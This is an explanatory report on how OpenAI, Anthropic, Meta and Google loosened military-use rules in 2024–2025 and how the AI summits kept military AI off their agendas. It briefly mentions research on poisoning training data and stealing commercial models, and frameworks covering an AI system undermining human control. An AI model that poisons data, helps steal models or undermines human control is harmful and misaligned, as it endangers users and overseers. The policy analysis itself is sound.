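# AI developers' turn to defence work in 2024–2025 and the debate over military AI at the AI summits

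## How the first two summits left military AI out, 2023–2024

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. Later summits were held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Developers (the companies that train the most capable models), including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, have taken part from the start.

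Armed forces also use AI, for work ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons, but the first two summits did not address these uses. In January 2024, between the two meetings, OpenAI removed the blanket ban on military use from its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. Over the following year, the other three developers also loosened limits or opened their models to defence agencies. Commentators later cited these changes as a reason to bring military AI into the summits, but people had already been objecting to its absence on other grounds before OpenAI changed its policy.

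### What Bletchley was about

The first summit, hosted by Britain, focused on "frontier AI". The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that mostly meant large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit that did not represent government policy. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, then steer its behaviour by training it on smaller, curated datasets. Because the resulting model can write code, translate, analyse data and summarise long documents for civilian or military users, the definition on its own neither included nor excluded military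 use.

The government's choice of risks left military AI out of the summit. Its initial definition of AI safety was broad: preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. Taken literally, that includes harm in war. The government then narrowed the summit to two categories of risk. The first was misuse, where a bad actor uses AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere in critical systems. The second was loss of control, where advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions. Officials added that they wanted to combat misuse "by non-state actors". Neither category covers an army that buys a model and uses it as intended.

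The UK government listed misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as harms it would leave to national governments and existing international processes. Military use is not on that list either, and appears nowhere in the introduction. Defence was never explicitly excluded, but the hosts' definition of the subject left it out.

The summit's scope also included a few "narrow" systems, built for a single task, if their capabilities were dangerous enough. On a generous reading, that might have covered a targeting system. In practice the summit dealt only with civilian applications, according to Vincent Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

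### The missing reason

On 7 September 2023, James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the summit "does not include defence" (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023, transcript of oral evidence). He made the remark in passing while answering a question about public support, and his answer gave no reason for the omission.

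The summit introduction also gives no reason for excluding military AI, and neither does the government's later written response to the same committee or a defence minister's speech in the Lords debate on the matter. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told a House of Commons committee that the meeting had concentrated on safety because investment in AI had surged and consumers and businesses could already use very powerful systems. That explains the choice of topic, but not why a discussion of powerful systems should leave out their military users.

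Outsiders have offered two explanations. The first, reported by Boulanin, is that the summit kept a narrow focus to avoid repeating or competing with existing processes, including the United Nations debates on military AI. This fits the government's statement that, on bias and misinformation, it wanted the summit to complement other work and not duplicate it. It also fits the UK's use of its UN Security Council presidency in July 2023 to hold the Council's first formal session on AI, where speakers discussed the military use of AI, including in nuclear command and control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned the session that people could misuse generative AI to develop weapons.

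The second explanation is China's attendance. In UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (August 2023), the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted that if China attended, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". Jones saw little hope of global consensus in any case, because UN talks on autonomous weapons, which Britain itself had at times blocked, were at a standstill. China did attend. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Michael Frank noted that the summit's discussion of cyber threats seemed limited to non-state actors, while in Washington much of that discussion was about China. He observed that the hosts had gone to some trouble to invite China and would hardly have wanted an argument between rivals.

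China's presence may help explain why military AI was left out, but it can't be the only reason. China takes part in the UN weapons talks and sent a representative to a 2024 summit on military AI, so its presence does not prevent discussion. It does make an agreed text harder to reach, and the British hosts wanted one. Twenty-eight states, including the United States and China, signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

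### Where governments did discuss military AI

The longest-running forum is in Geneva, under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. By 2023 its member states had spent ten years discussing autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has led the work. The group decides by consensus, so every member has a veto.

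In Boulanin's account of the May 2023 talks, the chair, Brazil's ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, proposed that states must not use such weapons if they cannot anticipate and control the effects. Some states wanted stricter wording, which the United States opposed, and Russia wanted the sentence deleted. The group eventually agreed that states must not use weapons that are incapable of being used lawfully, a formula Boulanin calls "rather tautological". A group of states led by Austria then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved their resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

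The Geneva talks deal with weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), to cover everything else that armies do with AI. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, covered uses such as command and control, logistics, personnel management and search and rescue, and 57 of the 80 governments present endorsed a "call to action". Civil society groups complained that it dwelt on the military benefits of AI and avoided autonomous weapons. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states backed a non-binding "blueprint for action", but more than a third of the 96 participants, including China, did not, The Japan Times (2024) reported. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also refused to sign, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian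 think tank CIGI.

The United States had its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of principles for armed forces. The US presented it at the Hague summit and issued a revised version in November 2023 for other states to endorse.

The division-of-labour argument has some merit, since these forums were active. But they dealt with the conduct of states. The Geneva talks cover weapons, so they exclude a language model that drafts intelligence summaries. REAIM and the American declaration do cover such uses, but only through texts that governments endorse voluntarily. In 2023 and 2024, the AI summit series was where governments asked developers for joint commitments about their most advanced models.

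### The Seoul commitments

At the second AI summit, held in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, the hosts added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the first summit's theme of safety, as Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson recount in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Some critics thought this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. The scope of the summits was evidently not fixed, since the hosts had widened it within about six months, but they did not add defence. South Korea was already preparing to host the REAIM summit in Seoul that September.

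Weapons came up in Seoul as something a model might help people build. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, ministers from 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI's help in making biological and chemical weapons.

For developers, the main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies and institutes signed, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among them. Others had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The core of it is a procedure:

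- Each developer assesses the severe risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it chose them.
- It describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.
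- If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit, in France. They promised to be open about how they implemented it, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The commitments do not mention military or defence use. A developer's home government may evaluate its models, advise on its thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish, but the commitments do not mention governments as customers. A couple of phrases could cover military work. Risk assessments should consider the context in which a developer deploys a model and its "foreseeable use and misuse", and developers should report publicly on the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their models. A conscientious signatory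 might well assess the risks of use by an army, but nothing in the text obliges it to refuse military customers or to tell the other signatories if it changes its policy on accepting them. OpenAI had already dropped its blanket ban on military use when it signed, which did not conflict with the commitments.

The arrangement is also voluntary. When an MP asked in July 2025 how the government would make sure companies kept their promises, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to do so. Clark added that its AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

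### The first objections

Many people criticised Bletchley's narrow scope at the time, but mostly for omissions other than military AI. The critics in Frank's account worried about bias, discrimination and jobs, and about large companies' influence over the agenda.

The objection about defence came a month later, from the Lords committee that had questioned Cartlidge. Its report of 1 December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, called the summit a welcome initiative that "did not cover defence", as quoted by Computer Weekly. The committee was concerned about the lack of agreed rules for AI in autonomous weapons. It wanted the government to include such weapons in the international cooperation it had just promoted at Bletchley. The report came out six weeks before OpenAI changed its policy, so that change cannot have prompted the objection.

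When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, they had a concrete example from the war in Gaza. Press reports that month had described Lavender, an Israeli military system that marks people as possible targets. A companion system, Gospel, marks places, according to Zena Assaad's article *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*, republished on johansen.se. Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, repeated that the summit had not covered defence and called the reports from Gaza "clear evidence of the urgency" of an international agreement on autonomous weapons. The full debate is on Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

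Only Baroness Hodgson, a Conservative member of the committee, looked ahead to later summits. In a speech carried in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), she congratulated the government on Bletchley, noted that weapon systems had not been part of the conversation there, and hoped that they would be "at future summits". She also cited Lavender and reports that its operators spent about 20 seconds considering each target. She said that companies and universities develop most AI and might sell it to the highest bidder, hostile or not. She did not mention companies' usage policies, although OpenAI had changed its policy three months earlier.

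Lord Hamilton, another Conservative on the committee, said that technology used to pass from defence research into private industry, but that defence now benefited from the vast research budgets of private companies. He took this as a reason for British forces to embrace AI, and did not suggest putting the subject on a summit agenda.

A month after the Seoul summit, Bree Megivern put the case more bluntly, calling military AI the "elephant in the room". Megivern, a fellow at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, wrote that AI safety efforts would be ineffective unless leaders also took steps to regulate military AI. Megivern, too, cited Lavender and Israel's conduct of the war as evidence. Megivern's opening argument does not draw on developers' policies.

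Lavender is an awkward example to use in arguing for changes to the summits in particular, because it is a specialised targeting system, not a general-purpose model, and so was outside the main subject of both meetings whoever used it. It is also not clearly an autonomous weapon, since according to published accounts a person approves each target, however hastily. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of a later SIPRI yearbook, place AI for targeting among "decision support systems", which have drawn international attention only since 2023. Lavender does show that harmful military AI could be left out of both the Geneva talks and the AI summits, but it is weaker evidence that a meeting about frontier models was the right place to deal with it.

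The British government never really took up the point about summits. According to Parallel Parliament, the Earl of Minto, replying for the Ministry of Defence in the April debate, called the Geneva expert group the most appropriate international forum for cooperation on autonomous weapons and did not respond to Hodgson's hope. He also rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement on such weapons as "a gift to our adversaries", arguing that humanitarian law already governs them.

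The written response two months earlier had been slightly more forthcoming. The committee had recommended applying the principles of the Bletchley Declaration to AI in defence. The UK government's *Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) said that those principles were already "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's own, and that the ministry would look at options for applying them more explicitly when it next revised its AI policy. The ministry would also work with the new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from frontier AI. This left open whether the summits should ever discuss defence. The position on weapons stayed the same after a change of government. In November 2025 the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty still named the Geneva talks as the appropriate forum, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

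## What OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google changed, January 2024 to February 2025

While governments kept discussion of weapons in Geneva and of other military AI in the REAIM meetings, four developers that took part in the AI summits, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, changed their own rules on defence work. Three of them did so after signing the Seoul commitments.

Before the changes, the four companies had different kinds of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models without making them available to download, so a customer who breaks their usage policies can lose that access. Meta lets people download its Llama models under a licence that forbids certain uses. Google's rule was a pledge about what Google itself would build.

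### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On a plain reading, this barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's products even for paperwork. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the deletion the same week.

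OpenAI had not announced the change to its military clause. It presented the new page as a rewrite for readability, and the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) still records only that the policies became clearer and gained "more service-specific guidance". Even people who monitor such changes could miss this one. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) logged the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service. Bai described the general prohibitions as the old ones rephrased with added examples, and did not mention the military clause.

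Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave The Intercept two explanations in successive emails. The first was that the company wanted universal principles that ordinary users could remember, now that they could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but confirmed that nobody, including the armed forces, could use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. In the second email, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and cited a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Only the second explanation accounts for the deletion of "military and warfare", which was already short and easy to remember.

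Heidy Khlaaf, a machine-learning safety specialist then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that the old policy had ruled out military work outright, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a legal test excludes little. She expected the models' biases and invented facts to make military operations less precise and increase civilian casualties. How far that is true depends on the task. The Intercept pointed out that ChatGPT could not fly a drone or fire a missile, and that US military staff already seemed to be using it for paperwork.

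Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that, given the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza, the deletion came at "a notable moment".

The new wording's ban on weapons leaves room for work on everything around the weapon, such as command and control. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to that work while claiming no involvement in weapons.

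OpenAI's next step made this distinction harder to maintain. On 4 December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, then combine the models with Anduril's hardware and software to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". The stated purpose was to protect US and allied personnel from attack by drones and "other aerial devices", according to the announcement carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Stone and Jain reported for Reuters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke of protecting US military personnel. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril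 to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described the deal as OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence.

OpenAI's changelog shows no revision of the usage policy between January 2024 and late January 2025. Unless the company granted an unpublished exception, the partnership had to comply with the ban on developing or using weapons. Arguing that it did is a stretch, though not absurd, since the targets are machines and the aim is to protect people from them. But counter-drone systems intercept drones as well as detect them, as Stone and Jain note, and Felix had listed destroying property among the uses that were still prohibited. A model that helps soldiers assess and respond to an incoming drone is also very close to the kind of support work Suchman had in mind. The weapons ban remains in the version of the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026.

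### Anthropic makes exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic's change was narrower and worked through contracts. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, contained no general ban on military customers, but it forbade users to produce, modify or design weapons. A clause against tracking people without their consent also covered facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". Intelligence agencies routinely track people without consent, so under these terms they could have used Claude, Anthropic's model, for little of their core work.

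The same document allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjusted the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judged the remaining safeguards adequate. That summer, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic announced such exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies", which could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activity.

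All other restrictions stayed, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's scale. That excluded any future model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show even a low level of autonomy.

Anthropic justified the move by citing the needs of public servants and what governments could do with the technology. Early warning of an attack, for instance, could open "a window for diplomacy". The June clause lets Anthropic loosen any restriction it thinks it safely can, so the promise to keep weapons off limits for government customers depends on the later announcement.

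Defence agencies gained access to Claude on 7 November 2024, when Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services. US intelligence and defence agencies could now use Claude within the data-analysis software that Palantir sells to governments, on a network accredited to Impact Level 6, which covers data classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. The companies listed fairly ordinary office tasks, such as finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing documents. They also promised to help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations", while leaving the decisions to them. The press release did not mention the usage policy or its limits.

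Those limits still applied. The news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, which a critic reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted Anthropic's terms at the time. They ruled out domestic surveillance as well as the uses the company had listed in the summer. They also let Anthropic consider an agency's willingness to engage in "ongoing dialogue" when setting restrictions.

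The critic who reposted *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* accepted that agencies would mostly put Claude to common uses, but argued that Anthropic's policy could not guarantee this when the model ran on Amazon hardware that Anthropic did not control and could not inspect. The objection is serious because Anthropic's general policy relies on detection and monitoring by its own staff, and Anthropic did not explain in either announcement how that would work on a classified network. The critic also concluded that Anthropic understood AI safety as preventing only unintended harm, which is too strong because the company still prohibited weapons work. When Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon in mid-2025, it reported that Claude was part of "mission workflows" on classified networks.

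### Meta keeps its ban and admits the Pentagon

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use of the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", espionage, weapon development and anything subject to US arms-export rules. But users run Llama on machines of their choosing, so Meta cannot see what they do with it unless they share the results.

On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that Chinese military researchers had ignored Meta's ban on military use. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. They trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.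 In a separate paper, two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company that Washington links to the army, described using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare strategies.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, calling their data "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT already had what Llama 2 had learned in its original training and needed only a modest amount of extra data. Still, the researchers did not explain how they had measured ChatBIT's performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. Their paper does show that the licence had not stopped them. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies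 in Singapore, later cited ChatBIT when it called for countries to pay closer attention to military use of open models.

Three days after the Reuters story, Meta made Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) and named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of their projects were mundane. Oracle, for example, was using Llama to combine information from aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.

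Scale AI's project was much closer to combat, since it was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The resulting model was called Defense Llama, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. None of Anthropic's stated exceptions went as far as planning operations.

Clegg's argument was mostly about China. He expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and thought that it should be built on American models. *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Deccan Herald, gave another motive, which Clegg had not mentioned. Two people with knowledge of the company said that its executives feared harsh regulation of open models, and that the ChatBIT story had heightened this fear. The ChatBIT story may have affected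 how Meta presented its decision three days later, but it is very unlikely to have caused the decision, because several of the partners had already started work.

Meta kept its general ban on military use. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats the military clause and extends it to materials covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons. The November 2024 change was therefore an exception for chosen governments. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells government agencies and their partners that they can request uses the licence prohibits, and that it will decide case by case.

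Meta soon expanded its list of chosen governments to include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced the addition of France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

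Neither Clegg nor Kaplan named any use that was still off limits to these agencies. Both wrote that countries are responsible for deploying AI ethically and lawfully, and both referred to the Political Declaration, the non-binding American text on military AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, kept a weapons ban that applied to the armed forces they accepted as users.

AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) made the main criticism of the decision, that it appeared to break Meta's own policy and posed a moral dilemma for everyone who used Llama. The first point is legally weak, because a company can grant exceptions to its own licence. But Meta's published policy, unlike Anthropic's, had no clause saying that governments might get different terms. The second point is stronger. Clegg credited open models' progress partly to thousands of outside developers,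 and until that week the terms they worked under had ruled out military use.

### Google withdraws its pledge on weapons

Google's rule dated from 2018, when the company faced protests from its own employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, with a list of applications that it would not pursue. A letter to Google from three US senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), quotes the four entries:

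- technologies likely to cause "overall harm"
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

None of these ruled out armed forces as customers. Google could have sold an army software for payroll or logistics without breaking its word.

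On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of four prohibitions. It explained its new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The new principles replaced the prohibitions with an assessment of whether the benefits of a piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported that the principles also promise "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. Of the four old entries, only the one on international law and human rights has a clear successor, since Google still undertakes to stay consistent with them. Google could now in principle decide to build a weapon, which the old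 list ruled out whatever the benefits.

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks. They also wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Only the last reason has much to do with weapons. The others explain why Google might update its principles, but they would apply equally well to a version that kept the list.

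The post does not mention weapons or the removal of the list. Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained about this in their letter of 19 February, writing that the new language gave no guidance on what Google would or would not develop. They asked whether Google was already developing or had deployed anything that could be considered a weapon. They also asked it to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before any work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

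In the same blog post, published the day it withdrew its pledge on weapons, Google announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish such frameworks before the Paris summit, and the update strengthened Google's compliance with those commitments. It covered model theft, misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control.

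### Four different acts

OpenAI best fits the description "the labs lifted their bans", but it kept its ban on weapons. Google was the only one of the four to withdraw a promise about weapons themselves.

| Developer and date | Kind of change | Users admitted | Uses still barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | Deleted the general ban on military use | Armed forces in general | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property |
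| Anthropic, summer 2024 (Palantir partnership 7 November) | Made contractual exceptions to its general policy | Selected government agencies, then US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations |
| Meta, 4 November 2024 | Made an exception to a licence that still bans military use | US defence and security agencies and their contractors, then those of allies | None named for the agencies admitted; all military use for everyone else |
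| Google, 4 February 2025 | Withdrew a pledge about its own work | No new group; the pledge had not excluded armed forces | No fixed list for weapons; work must be consistent with international law and human rights |

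## The Paris summit and the argument that military AI could no longer be left out, 2025

The third AI summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, six days after Google withdrew its pledge on weapons. France chaired the two-day meeting with India and renamed it the AI Action Summit. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the 2026 SIPRI yearbook, the hosts wanted to look beyond the dangers of frontier AI and give more attention to practical benefits and who receives them. Safety remained on the programme, alongside diversity and sustainability.

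### A civilian summit with a military fringe

The summit's main text was explicitly limited to civilian AI, a limit the British hosts had not put in writing when they introduced Bletchley. Three days before the summit, EU officials sent national delegations the text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A footnote restricted it to "civil applications and use of AI only", and the only reason it gave was that earlier summits had taken the same approach. The text still touched on war by calling for a global reflection on AI that would include humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

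By Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's count, 62 states signed the final statement, along with the African Union and the European Union. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United Kingdom cited concerns about national security and global governance.

On the first afternoon, the French defence ministry held the "Military Talks" at the École Militaire. According to the ministry's *AI Action Summit*, the programme covered AI on the battlefield, the testing of AI models and ways to run them with little computing power. One round table was called "Frontier AI in Defence: Opportunities and Risks". So people in Paris discussed military use of the models that had been the subject of Bletchley, but at a side event for the defence world. Tilenni (2025), in *Paris AI Action Summit*, reported that Sébastien Lecornu, the defence minister, opened the event by repeating that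 France wanted to be Europe's leading military AI power and one of the top three in the world.

On the same day, the French generative AI developer Mistral announced a partnership with the German defence company Helsing. They planned to develop vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce actions, to help people and AI work together on the battlefield. Khatsenkova (2025), in *Military community gathers in Paris to discuss how AI is impacting conflict*, took the partnership as a sign that the summit was already encouraging military cooperation in Europe.

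The summit also produced the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems, dated 11 February. According to *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a later French submission to the UN, the declaration's backers promise not to let an autonomous weapon system make life-or-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. *Amendement N°AE2* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026), a French parliamentary amendment, quotes a second pledge, that humans will remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of military AI.

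The declaration still permits a weapon that chooses its own targets if it is under some human control, so it is weaker than the promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons that Saintoul and colleagues described. France, its main sponsor, was not responding to Google, because it had already told the UN in 2024 that it regarded "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" as prohibited.

Far fewer governments backed the declaration than signed the main statement. Sofia Romansky, an analyst at the Dutch think tank HCSS, counted 26 soon after the summit, most of them European. France later gave the number as 28. Neither pledge deals with what a developer may sell to an army.

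### Too little military AI, or too much

Critics disagreed about whether the summit had neglected military AI or promoted it. As the summit opened, Taysir Mathlouthi, EU advocacy officer at the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, called the lack of any meaningful dialogue on the subject "a glaring omission" (*AI-fuelled warfare is the terrifying reality that the tech sector refuses to discuss*, Middle East Eye, 2025).

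Her case rested on the war in Gaza. Besides Lavender, she cited reports that Israeli intelligence units had used Microsoft's Azure cloud for surveillance, and that Israel's military had used Google's Vertex AI platform to identify potential threats. She also complained that the organisers had kept out the people most likely to raise these issues. She said the organisers had not answered her organisation's emails, even those asking for help with visas, and that many groups from poorer countries could not afford the trip.

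Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, objected that week to "the prominence of military AI across the Summit agenda". They saw it as a sign that the idea of an AI race had taken over, and they expected this to spread unreliable tools and enrich defence contractors.

These complaints are compatible, because the Paris summit gave military AI a prominent place as something to build and buy, at an event with manufacturers and an industrial exhibition, but largely left out how governments might restrain it. Mathlouthi slightly overstated the absence. Romansky, who spoke at the Military Talks, reported that civil society had taken part in them, and thought the summit "broke status quo" by addressing military AI at all. But Mathlouthi did not get the disclosure of companies' military partnerships or the binding international standards for such contracts that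 she wanted.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised the agenda for neglecting discrimination, sustainability and human rights, but did not raise military AI.

### The argument from the developers' turn

Mathlouthi's objection would stand even if no developer had ever changed its rules. Another argument depends on those changes:

1. An agenda limited to civilian AI makes sense only if civilian and military AI are separable.
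2. Developers' own limits on military use helped to keep them apart.
3. Between January 2024 and February 2025, developers loosened those limits.
4. A summit on the safety of these models therefore now omits one of their major uses.

None of the commentators discussed here makes the whole argument. They supply parts of it, on evidence of very different quality.

The claim that civilian and military AI are hard to separate has the best support. Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, made it in an April 2024 Financial Times article, which Today in the Markets reposted in full as *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*. She noted that "dual use" technologies were blurring the line between the two. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all announced AI safety institutes, but none governed military use, and Schaake questioned how meaningful political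 discussions of AI safety could be if they left it out.

Schaake blamed governments more than companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that are "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A model sold to both offices and armies is hard to classify under that rule. When she wrote, only one of the four developers, OpenAI, had changed its policy, and she did not mention the change.

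A year later, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gave a technical reason why military and commercial AI are hard to separate. Armed forces are using models that are not separate from commercial ones, so they can inherit the same weaknesses. The paper cites research on extracting training data from models, corrupting the web-scale datasets that developers train on, and stealing part of a commercial language model. These experiments did not involve military systems, but if a military system is built on a commercial model, an attacker may be able to tamper with that model long before it reaches a classified network.

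Khlaaf and Myers West also link general-purpose models to targeting, which the Lavender example alone does not do. They cite reports that Israeli forces used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. The transcripts and translations may then feed into systems such as Lavender, so a mistranslation could lead the system to misidentify a target.

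There is much less evidence that developers' own limits had kept civilian and military AI separate. Khlaaf came closest to making this claim in January 2024, when she pointed out that OpenAI's old policy had ruled out all military work. That policy did obstruct a formal Pentagon contract, but military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT. Chinese military researchers had also built on Llama despite its licence. Google's pledge on weapons was still in force when, according to the reports Mathlouthi cited, Israel's military used Vertex AI in Gaza.

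The developers loosened their limits on military use, but the critics said little about it. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Anduril's partnership with OpenAI but not the change in OpenAI's usage policy. Mathlouthi wrote within a week of Google's announcement and discussed Google's contracts without mentioning the pledge. Both critiques focus on what companies supply to armies rather than on their published rules.

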